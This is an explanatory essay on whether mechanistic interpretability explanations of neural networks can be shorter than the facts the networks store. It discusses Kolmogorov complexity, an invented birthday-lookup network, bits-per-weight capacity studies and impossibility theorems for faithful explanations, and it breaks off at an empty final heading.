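# Explaining how a neural network computes without restating everything it knows

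## What a trained network stores and what an explanation of it could be

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Designers fix the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers by repeatedly correcting the network's errors on many examples. Neural networks now write text and software, recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins, but for the most part nobody can explain in detail how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

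A network trained on a large part of the world's writing learns a vast number of facts. An explanation that accounts for every answer the network gives may have to repeat all of those facts, which would make it too long for anyone to read, let alone check. Whether it has to repeat them depends on what we want explained and what counts as an explanation.

### Weights, training and the forward pass

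A neural network consists of layers of small processing units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, which is a number called a weight or parameter. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. It passes the result to the next layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of a network that processes images might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

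A forward pass is one complete run of the network from input to output. In a language model, the input is a piece of text turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass with the same weights.

The weights start out as random numbers, and training changes them. The training program runs a forward pass on an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of the error. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold whatever helped to reduce the error, but the procedure doesn't assign particular facts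 to particular places in the network.

Some of what a network learns is general skill. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model stored it. Other answers have to be stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a hacking contest at a Chinese university that began in 2014. The year can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model that gets it right must have stored it. A network's world knowledge consists of the facts and regularities that it took from its training data and that no short rule generates. Its machinery is the general steps by which it finds, combines and uses what it has stored.

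Reasoning ability and factual recall seem to change differently as the technology improves. Small recent models match much larger ones from a few years earlier on reasoning tests. But Li compared 100 models with public weights and found no detectable relationship between release date and how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall.

### Three things one might explain

An imaginary example, the birthday network, helps show what an explanation of a network could explain. The network has 100 million weights, and its only job is to output the date of birth of any of one million people when given their name. It is always correct, and each date is one of 32,768 days, a span of just under ninety years. Its outputs for other names don't matter here.

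Researchers have trained networks similar to this one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people from triples such as a name, the word "birthday" and a date, and trained language models only on these biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of data because no fact in it follows from any other, which also makes it useful here.

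A lookup table, which pairs every name with its date and contains no general rule, completely explains which outputs the birthday network gives. It doesn't explain how the network gets from a name to a date. Two networks could have identical lookup tables but find the date differently. One might compare the incoming name with each stored name in turn, while the other might compute a number from the letters and go straight to the entry at that position.

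A dataset, a design and a short training program explain how training produced a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. Someone who knows every line of that code and has the data can rebuild the network without knowing how it tells a cat from a dog.

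Mechanistic interpretability mostly seeks to explain how a network computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) situate this aim using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical device that carries it out. Anyone with a neural network's weights can list every multiplication it performs, so the lowest level is already known, but a description of the algorithm is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that only produces the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer.

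### Measuring a description in bits

To judge whether an explanation can be shorter than what a network knows, we need to measure the length of both in the same way. We can use description length, which is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. For example, specifying one day out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, because 15 yes-or-no choices distinguish 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 cases.

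The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of this dependence by allowing any computer program as a description. The complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. The choice of programming language still changes K(x), but by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

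The conditional description length of x given y, in its Kolmogorov form K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is a list of a million dates and x is the same list in reverse order, that program is very short. Morris and colleagues define how much of a text x a model has memorised as K(x) minus K(x | model), the amount by which having the model shortens the description of the text.

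No program can compute K(x) for every x. The size of x after compression by an ordinary program, such as one that makes zip files, gives a practical upper bound. Grünwald and Vitányi set out a counting argument that gives a lower bound for most strings. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−k</sup> programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2<sup>k</sup> can be shortened by more than k bits. Most strings therefore have no description much shorter than themselves, and these are the strings without a pattern.

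### The birthday network in numbers

If the million names are in alphabetical order, the dates can be written one after another at 15 bits each, which takes 15 million bits, or about 1.9 megabytes. On paper, with fifty people to a page, the table would fill 20,000 pages. If the dates follow no pattern, the counting argument applies. Whatever notation is chosen, fewer than one in a million of all possible tables of this size can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

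Real birthdays have some patterns, since more births fall in some months than in others and twins share a date. Li allows for similar patterns in the founding years of institutions, where a sensible guess at the period narrows the possibilities to about 500 years but still leaves about 9 bits per institution that the guess can't supply. Regularities like these would reduce the 15 million bits without changing their order of magnitude. But if a fixed formula gave everyone's date from the spelling of their name, the formula could replace the whole table.

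The figure is also a conditional description length, because it counts only the bits needed to describe the dates when the list of names is already given. A network has to distinguish the names as well, and Allen-Zhu and Li count the bits for this separately. With their pool of 160 million possible names, their approximation adds about 7 bits per person.

Could 100 million weights hold this much? Measurements of how many bits a weight can store vary, partly because the experiments differ.

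| Source | What the models had to store | Bits per weight | Room in 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times in training | about 2 | 200 million bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | about 3.6 | 360 million bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | about 0.8 | 80 million bits |

Even by the lowest estimate, the network has five times the room that the dates need. The weights themselves, at 16 bits each, fill 200 megabytes, over a hundred times the size of the date table. A complete account of the network's answers can therefore be much shorter than the network and still be far too long for a person to read.

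The procedure is to read the name, find the entry and write the date. A program that does this has to search a sorted list, pick out the 15 bits at the matching position and convert a day number into a calendar date. It would fit in a few kilobytes. At 4 kilobytes, it would be less than a four-hundredth the size of the dates, and it would hardly grow if the list went from one million people to ten million. The program is a short description of one way to do the network's task, but only examining the network could establish whether the network does it that way.

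### Why compression looks like understanding, and what faithfulness adds

The idea that length is related to understanding comes from science. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin treats a theory as a program that calculates the facts, and holds that the smaller the program, the better the theory. Any finite set of facts has a theory as long as the facts themselves, which just lists them, and Chaitin doesn't count it as an explanation. His view relies on a link between compression and prediction. We don't need to store separately what a theory lets us predict, so a short theory that covers many observations must have captured some regularity in them.

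Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think the link is close but deny that the two are the same. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue, by copying it in shorthand, and would have understood the heavens no better for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say much the same of zip files. To separate structure from leftovers, Queloz and Beckmann use a standard formula that splits the description of some data D into two parts,

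L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of a model M and L(D | M) is the length of what remains to be written once one has the model. The model compresses the data if the sum is smaller than L(D), the length of the raw data. With Kepler's laws as M, a few numbers per planet and some small corrections are all that remains. With patternless birth dates as D, the sum stays at about 15 million bits whatever M one tries. One can move the dates out of the second term by putting a table into the first, but one cannot get rid of them.

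An explanation can be short and true but leave out too much. Nobody could work out a single birthday from "The network looks up birthdays." An explanation must therefore also be faithful, meaning that a reader can recover the network's behaviour from it, exactly or within a stated error. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, define the strictest version, in which a fixed program given the explanation and any input must be able to compute the network's output probabilities to any desired precision. They rule out explanations that only identify the network, since a serial number would do that. They also require shortness because people can read and remember only so much, which rules out a text of 20,000 pages, though a short text may still be unintelligible.

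The dispute is about how these two demands apply to networks that store a great deal of information. Lillicrap and Kording expect no compact account of such a network to work as well as the network does, because most of its information comes from a world that can't be compressed. Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that explanations should give up complete faithfulness. Others reply that the few kilobytes are the explanation of the birthday network, and that it may take the dates as given. Some would rather shorten the account of the computation than the description of the network, and some would let the explanation include running the network whenever a fact is needed. They disagree about whether knowledge and machinery can be separated at all in a network that nobody designed, and about how much of the network an explanation has to cover.

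## The argument that an explanation must be as long as the knowledge

The birthday network is invented, and random dates are about the hardest material to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording argue that real networks are about as hard to summarise. They wrote for neuroscientists, who would like a short account of how the brain works. They used artificial networks as the easier test case because a researcher can read every weight and run any experiment. If nobody can find a short account of how these networks work, finding one for the brain is unlikely.

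Set out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

1. A system that performs well in a rich domain needs a very large number of facts about that domain.
2. Most of these facts don't follow from one another or from any short rule, so they don't compress.
3. An explanation that works, in the sense that someone could use it to do what the system does, has to contain the facts.
4. People understand only what is compact.

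It follows that no explanation of such a system can both work and be something a person understands.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, and Lillicrap and Kording think they have largely failed. They describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still hold a lot of information about how to play better. We therefore can't keep only the most important rules and expect a small loss. In complex domains, they say, the more compressed approximations tend to perform badly.

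Go is an odd example for this purpose, though, because its rules fit on a page and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end. The Kolmogorov complexity of perfect play is therefore small. In practice the program would never finish, since even the reasonably probable games number about 10<sup>1600</sup> by Lillicrap and Kording's rough count. Go players lack a short account that gives an answer in a usable time, and more facts about the world wouldn't help them.

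The balloon example fits premise 2 much better. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing this, and no theory predicts it. Lillicrap and Kording apply the same point to the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people can recognise, and suggest that we know more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. The total could therefore range from 120 kilobytes, about the length of a slim book, at four bytes per kind to 30 gigabytes at one megabyte per kind. The example makes it plausible that some knowledge is incompressible, but gives little indication of how much.

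The argument's real-world example is networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into categories. Researchers had tried to shrink these networks, for instance by training a small network to imitate a large one. As of 2019, they couldn't readily get below about 100,000 weights, with one possible exception. At 32 bits each, that is 400 kilobytes, and the small network was no easier to read than the large one. But the failure to compress the networks further is weak evidence that they have no shorter description, because it depends on how good the methods were in 2019.

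The argument also doesn't apply to everything a brain or a network does. Lillicrap and Kording expect short models to succeed where the world is simple, and their example is the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads.

### Explaining the training recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining what produced a trained network instead of trying to communicate the network itself. They note that the papers on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and AlexNet, an image classifier, already do this. Each paper names a task and a source of data, then describes the architecture, the loss function, the rule for changing the weights and the optimisation method. The last four fit into small equations and recipes, but the data can't be compressed in this way. One could read out the contents and label of every image to a colleague, who still wouldn't grasp them as a whole. Understanding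 is therefore limited to the compact principles.

They value this kind of understanding because it is useful. Someone who knows the recipe can change it and apply it to a new problem, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little beyond the original task. They also have some hope for neuroscience, because the brain's anatomy and learning rules may have a description of manageable size even if everything a person has learned does not. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of that is redundant, and only some of our 20,000 or so genes are likely to matter for the brain. They would like neuroscientists to focus more on how the brain learns to work and less on how it works.

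The training recipe doesn't explain how the resulting network computes, because two runs of the same recipe can yield networks that compute differently if they start from different random weights.

Nobody can write down the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict how the gas behaves. A physicist might object that a network could have a similarly short description. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are all alike, can trade places and have short memories, whereas a brain cell may be unique and its memory may reach back to the animal's birth. If we swapped the weights that store two people's dates in the birthday network, every average over the weights would stay the same, but the network would get two birthdays wrong. They grant that a rough mid-level model may be useful, for example for predicting eye movements, but deny that it could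 do what the brain does in a domain full of arbitrary facts.

### The ten-terabyte manual

The same worry came up, this time with numbers, in the comments on Lee Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda for mechanistic interpretability. *Sparsify* proposes judging a description of a network by its accuracy and length, and seeks methods that give the best trade-off between the two. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activity inside the original network as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

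Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that there are good reasons to expect a full explanation of a network's behaviour to be about as large as the network. For a 10-terabyte model, one should perhaps expect a manual of about 10 terabytes, or 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Greenblatt also mentioned three ways the task might be smaller. Human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books, presumably because it wouldn't have to explain things the reader already knows, such as what a balloon is. The manual might also never exist in full, with each passage written only when someone asks for it. Or we might not need anything close to a full explanation, depending on how much of the network has to be covered.

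Sharkey found the estimate reasonable and asked whether AI systems could do most of the work. Greenblatt thought this was plausible, and probably necessary for explaining a whole network from its parts, but wanted people to acknowledge that a "short" or "sparse" description could still be enormous. Lillicrap and Kording had also said that a superhuman AI might one day understand networks that people can't.

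Having an AI read the manual avoids premise 4 but doesn't address the others. The manual is still as long as before, and people need a reason to trust the AI's summary of it. Greenblatt gave the programme about a 5% chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up the research.

The manual may not need to be as long as the network. Erik Jenner, another participant, shared Greenblatt's intuition about sparse autoencoders but added that a program written to be as short as possible could be far shorter than the network and still match its loss, and probably wouldn't resemble a neural network at all. The weights of the birthday network, for instance, take up far more space than the dates it stores. If the argument is about knowledge, the length of the manual should depend on how much of it the network contains, and the size of the network's file is only an upper limit.

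### How many bits of fact a weight holds

Researchers have measured this by training networks on data whose information content they know exactly. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each invented person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study, 263 employers and two pronouns. This allows about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible people, so describing one takes about 47.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure for this kind of data. The city where the person works adds no information, because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculate the smallest number of bits a network must hold to reach its accuracy, and divide by the number of weights.

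The result of 2 bits per weight, which would let one person's attributes fit into about 24 weights, depends on good conditions. If the network sees each fact 100 times during training instead of 1,000, the figure drops to 1 bit. If seven eighths of the training text is also junk, the capacity for useful facts falls by a further factor of 20. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training does not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits lowers it to 0.7 bits per weight.

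Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 symbols, each picked at random from 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to write down the strings with the help of the trained network's predictions, and counted that saving as memorised. For networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the saving grew with the amount of data and then stopped at around 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, since training may miss the best possible weights.

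A newer study seems at first to contradict this. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer, the standard design for language models, that could learn a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" without error. They suspected that earlier studies had trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little, so they showed each fact up to 40,000 times and searched much more widely for good settings. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width of the network grew only with the logarithm of that number, which means capacity grew exponentially with width.

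The number of bits per weight depends on which weights are counted. At the largest size, the main body of the network had only 4,617 weights. Each of the 49,920 facts picks out one of 16,640 entities, so together they contain about 700,000 bits, more than 4,617 weights could hold even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which contains a row of numbers for every entity and made up 99% of all weights at that size. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for their six largest sets of facts, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. The figure seems to be levelling off.

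We can now redo the estimate for the manual. A 10-terabyte model with 16 bits per weight has 5 trillion weights.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Most the model could store | Books the length of *Moby-Dick* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 0.6 terabytes | 0.6 million |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04 to 2.19 | 1.3 to 1.4 terabytes | 1.3 to 1.4 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.3 terabytes | 2.3 million |

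This is a large extrapolation, since the networks studied by Morris and colleagues and by Basareh and colleagues were many thousands of times smaller. It also assumes that the model is full and that all of its capacity goes to facts, when some must go to grammar and reasoning. The measurements still shorten Greenblatt's manual only by a factor of 4 to 16. Reading 1.3 million books at one a week would take about 25,000 years. Much smaller models have the same problem. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

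### How far the facts compress

These experiments mostly used random data, which are designed to be incompressible. For real facts, the best evidence comes from Li, who tested language models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Release date made no detectable difference. By one estimate, general capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept pace, scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times the rise that Li measured. Developers have good reason to want small models that know a lot, so their failure to fit more facts into a model of a given size suggests that doing so is hard.

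But Li chose the questions to be incompressible. He left out anything a model could compute by rule, as well as machine learning researchers, because a model could guess their field too easily. So the study supports the claim that some facts resist compression, but it doesn't measure what share of a network's contents they make up.

Basareh and colleagues also tried facts that partly follow from one another. In one set the relations were symmetric, like being a sibling, and in another some relations combined two others, as a grandmother is a parent's mother. With 360 or more facts, these sets needed smaller networks than random facts did, so the networks must have used the regularities. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the structured facts needed networks as large as the random ones did.

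A network may have stored facts one by one that a simple rule would generate. Someone who noticed the rule could use it to describe the network's answers more briefly than the network stores them, but the rule would not be how the network produces those answers.

Ordinary knowledge is presumably a mixture of facts that can be inferred from others and facts that are arbitrary. Rubber stretches and holds air, so someone who knows a little physics won't be surprised that balloons are often rubber, but the colour of the balloons in the song is arbitrary. Figures from Morris and colleagues suggest how much a network must already have compressed its training text. A recent model with 8 billion weights took up 32 gigabytes and its training text about 7 terabytes, so it can't have kept more than a small fraction of that text word for word. In their own experiments, networks memorised individual passages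 until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. Training may therefore have already done the easy compression by the time anyone tries to explain a large model. If we use "world knowledge" only for what no short rule generates, premise 2 is true by definition, and the dispute is about how much of that knowledge there is.

### Does understanding have to be compact?

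Lillicrap and Kording hold premise 4 tentatively. They say that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding, but that people may yet find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. His example is a logic student who has crammed for an exam. The student may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that the lecturer has never memorised, but a student who forgets one step is lost. The lecturer remembers a few basic facts and methods and can rebuild the proof from them. Wilkenfeld also argues that if the world is more complicated than anything a person can hold in their head, then whatever people have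 when we say they understand it must be simpler than the world.

One objection is that some understanding involves no compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, though that fact isn't a compressed form of anything. He answers that his theory only ranks people by how well they understand. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can say more about what happened and so understands the delay better. This seems right, but it weakens the theory as support for premise 4. If a single uncompressed fact can give some understanding, then compactness improves understanding but isn't required for it.

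Other philosophers give compactness a less central role. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti list five conditions for understanding something as well as anyone could: sufficient representational accuracy, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. Length isn't one of them, though an explanation may have to be short to be intelligible. Wilkenfeld's earlier *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) tied understanding to the ability to manipulate a mental representation. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two approaches, treating what we understand as a network of connected ideas that can also be compressed. Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, since Queloz and Beckmann's stenographer shortens a catalogue of planetary positions without understanding the planets.

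A person probably still couldn't understand a million books' worth of facts all at once, but a written explanation can be much longer than what any one reader takes in. People use encyclopaedias without reading them from beginning to end. Even Wilkenfeld asks only for the information that is useful in a given context, and allows some specific data to be stored as they are. By that standard, someone who knew how the birthday network finds a date could understand the network quite well without knowing any of the dates.

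Wilkenfeld's remarks on calculators also bear on Sharkey's suggestion. He says that scientists who need a computer for their calculations still understand their subject, because they know what kind of result to expect and know the theory well enough to use the machine. Someone who only knows which button to press doesn't understand much. A person who relies on an AI to read the manual could be in either position.

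### A working model and an explanation

Premise 3 seems to me the most doubtful of the four, or at least the one the conclusion depends on most, given how little argument supports it.

 

Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for explaining a network. They say a good intermediate language for describing networks would let us write code that builds a powerful image classifier or Go player directly, with no training. They reject mid-level models of the brain because they think such models couldn't work in a complicated environment. An explanation that met this standard could replace the network, but explanations don't usually have to do that. A librarian can explain how to find a book in the library without reciting the books. The difference is hard to see in tic-tac-toe, because its three rules are enough both to play the game and to explain how to play it.

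We have good reason to want an explanation to work, since otherwise almost anything could pass for one. Jenner made the related point under *Sparsify* that if we accept a much higher loss in return for a shorter description, we could just train a smaller network, which nobody would call an explanation of the larger one. So anyone who drops premise 3 needs another test of whether an explanation is faithful.

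Lillicrap and Kording's own proposal doesn't satisfy premise 3 either. They count a training recipe as real understanding of how the network came about, yet the recipe contains none of the facts. It refers to a dataset, which someone must supply before the recipe can produce a working network. If that explanation can leave out the data, why can't an explanation of how the network computes leave out the stored facts? One possible answer is that the training data come as a separate file that people can open and inspect, while nobody has a list of what the weights store or a clear way to separate the facts from the steps that use them.

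Lillicrap and Kording hope that the way a brain turns data into computation may be understandable even if the data aren't, and they accept that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet. But they also think it may be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and they suggest that researchers start looking for ways to prove this.

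## What the impossibility theorems prove

Three recent papers offer proofs of the kind Lillicrap and Kording hoped for. They use Kolmogorov complexity to show that an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour it explains. In effect they prove premise 3, that a working explanation has to contain the facts, but only for one strict meaning of "explanation". None of them proves premise 2, that the facts don't compress.

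### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang prove that four things can't all be true at once: a network works in a complicated environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation. In a talk about the theorem, they show that giving up any one of these makes the other three easy to achieve. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" can be explained completely in one line, but it is useless. A program that repeats whatever the user types performs perfectly and is just as easy to explain, because its task is trivial. A good chatbot's code and weights explain it completely, but they are too long for a person to understand. The weights of a model with 7 billion of them, stored at 4 bits each, take up 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need about seven years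 to read them.

The impossibility theorems prove only that the explanation has to be long, and don't define what people can understand. For comparison, the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, and the birthday network's dates take up 64 times as many. The explanation also can't be a long text with an obvious pattern, because a short program could replace such a text.

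The theorems measure performance by perplexity, which is one divided by the probability the network gives to the right answer. If that probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. The birthday network always gives the right answer probability 1, so its log perplexity is zero. The theorems measure the complexity of the environment by the average of K(y | x), the description length of the right answer y given the question x.

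For every question x, every answer y and every completely faithful explanation e of what the network does with x, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + |e| + 2 log(|e| + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c.

Q(y | x) is the probability the network gives to y, |e| is the length of the explanation in bits, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network, the question or the answer. Averaging both sides over the questions and correct answers that occur in an environment gives the result about performance.

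### Why the inequality holds

Suppose we ask a network when the Chinese hacking contest began, and it assigns probability 1/2 to 2013 and 1/4 each to 2014 and 2015. A friend has the question and a completely faithful explanation of the network's response, but doesn't know the right answer. How many more bits does the friend need to identify it?

1. Complete faithfulness means that a fixed program, the interpreter, can compute the network's probabilities from the explanation. So the friend can work out all three.
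2. The friend divides the line from 0 to 1 among the answers in a fixed order, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The year 2013 gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, 2014 gets 0.5 to 0.75, and 2015 gets the rest.
3. We send a correction code that points to the right stretch. In binary, every fraction that begins 0.10 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the two bits 10 are enough to pick out 2014.
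4. The interpreter, a decoder for the correction code, the explanation and the code itself now make up a program that outputs 2014 when given the question. By definition, no such program can be shorter than K(y | x).

In general, an answer with probability Q needs a correction code of about −log Q bits, which is the log perplexity. Suzuki and Wang allow up to 4 bits more because the interpreter only approximates the probabilities. The term 2 log(|e| + 1) is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins, which is 48 for an explanation of 15 million bits. The constant c covers the interpreter, the decoder and some small conversion overhead.

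Rearranging the inequality shows that, apart from the small terms, the explanation must be at least as long as K(y | x) minus the log perplexity. This difference is the number of bits that the network's predictions save in describing the answer, which is close to what Morris and colleagues count as memorised. An answer that follows from a short rule, such as the sum of two numbers, has a small K(y | x), so it adds almost nothing to the minimum length.

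### Facts, chance and rare details

A complicated environment doesn't always require a long explanation. For example, suppose a network has to predict a thousand tosses of a fair coin. The shortest description of the results usually takes about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible predictor has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits, so the lower bound on the explanation's length is zero. "Each toss is fair" explains the best predictor completely. Suzuki and Wang note that entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable the answers are, therefore gives no bound on the explanation. They need answers that are fixed but patternless, like those in the birthday table. In their extreme example, the right output is always the same patternless string, so the entropy is zero however complex the string is.

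Suzuki and Wang reject a more obvious measure of the environment, the Kolmogorov complexity of its whole probability distribution. This is the length of the shortest program that computes how likely each answer is to each question. A network whose complete explanation is shorter than that program by more than a constant can't match the environment exactly, so it can't reach the lowest possible perplexity. They reject the measure because they prove that such a network can still get as close to that perplexity as anyone likes.

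The proof starts with a simple distribution over infinitely many possible answers. It then raises the probability of one very rare answer, a long patternless string, by a tiny amount and lowers the probability of another answer by the same amount. Any program that computes the new distribution exactly can be used to find the string by searching for the answer whose probability went up, so the program must be about as long as the string. A network that ignores the change has a short explanation and performs almost perfectly. Nearly all the complexity of a distribution can therefore lie in details that almost never matter. The average of K(y | x) avoids this problem because it weights each answer by its probability.

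Nobody can compute that average for a real environment. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if a short program could do what large language models do, their theorem would be no obstacle to explaining it. They hypothesize that no such program exists, since no program wrote text well enough before large language models. That is reasonable, but it is historical evidence and not part of the proof. The theorem also sets no limit on how long programs can run, so it doesn't rule out a short explanation of a perfect Go player. Suzuki and Wang leave such limits to future work.

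### One question or a million

For the birthday network, the bound is too weak to rule out even an empty explanation. If we ask for one person's date, the answer has 15 bits and the network is certain of it, so the explanation must have at least 15 bits minus the constant. But the constant includes an interpreter and a decoder, which would take up thousands of bits, so the lower bound is negative. Averaging over all million names doesn't help, because each answer has the same 15 bits.

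This seems right for explanations of single answers. Suzuki and Wang allow a separate explanation for each input, and by their definition "3 May 1961" completely explains what the network does with one name. They add that a single explanation for all inputs has to be about as long as the longest explanation that any one input requires. For the birthday network, that is still 15 bits, but by the counting argument, a text that lets someone recover every date needs about 15 million bits.

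The bound for a single input can't be much larger than the right answer, because writing out the answer is already one way to describe it. By Suzuki and Wang's figures for reading, a 500-word page holds about 16,000 bits. If people only asked a chatbot for one-page answers, the theorem could never require more than about a page of explanation, however much the chatbot knew.

The lower bound on the explanation's length reaches the size of what a network knows only if a single answer draws on all of it. For example, an input could list all million names, with the list of all million dates as the right answer. K(y | x) is then about 15 million bits and the log perplexity is still zero, so the explanation must also have about 15 million bits. The birthday network reads only one name at a time, but a few lines of code could pass it the listed names in turn. Adding those lines to a complete explanation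 of the network would give a complete explanation of the combined program, so the explanation of the network alone must already contain nearly 15 million bits.

The same method works for a language model answering a long list of questions, but each answer the model is unsure of adds to the log perplexity and lowers the bound. If a model can reliably recall a terabyte of patternless facts, an explanation that covers every question and works without the model must be about a terabyte long. The averaged form of the theorem, applied to ordinary conversations, requires a far shorter explanation.

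### What a standalone explanation costs

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines the behaviour to be explained as a finite list of inputs with the network's outputs. The explanation must turn inputs into outputs by itself, and someone must be able to check it without access to the network. According to the paper's theorem, an exact explanation of this kind can't be much smaller than the shortest program that produces the same outputs.

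This is because a standalone explanation becomes such a program once we add a short piece of code that passes each input through the explanation's parts in the right order. The resulting program simulates the network on every input in the list, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. For a list of a thousand names, the explanation needs about 15,000 bits, and for a million names, about 15 million. If the list contained sums of eight-digit numbers instead, a few lines of code would be enough even for 10<sup>16</sup> entries.

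The paper's practical point is that explanations often look short because they leave out parts that a user would need. These include adapters and decoders, which translate the network's inputs and outputs into the terms of the explanation and back, selectors, which determine which rule applies to which input, and corrections for cases where the rules fail. A certificate, with which someone can check the explanation, also counts towards its length. Any of the first three can hide all of the birthday network's dates:

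- **An adapter.** In some countries, identity numbers begin with the holder's date of birth. "Read the first six digits of the identity number" is a very short rule, but whatever converts names into identity numbers has to contain the dates.
- **A selector.** We could write 32,768 rules, each of which outputs one fixed date. Every rule is trivial, but assigning each name to its rule takes 15 bits per person.
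- **Corrections.** "Everyone was born on 1 January 1970" is true of about 30 people in a million. The list of exceptions is almost as long as the original table.

Explanations based on sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because applying one also requires the autoencoder's large dictionary. A reader without the network would need another way to match text to items in the dictionary, since the autoencoder works on the network's internal activity, not on text.

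Explaining only some of the inputs, or all of them approximately, shortens the explanation if the omitted parts are simple to describe. Specifying the names that begin with Q takes a few words, but specifying the names for which a rule happens to work may take as much space as listing the answers.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* also reports experiments on a variety of models, in which explanations were much larger once the omitted parts were counted. The paper recommends that researchers report the size of everything an explanation needs, which seems sensible whenever someone claims to have compressed a network. But a large increase doesn't show how short a complete explanation could have been, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program. The increase also isn't a fault in an explanation that people are meant to use alongside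 the network.

### How wrong a simpler explanation must be

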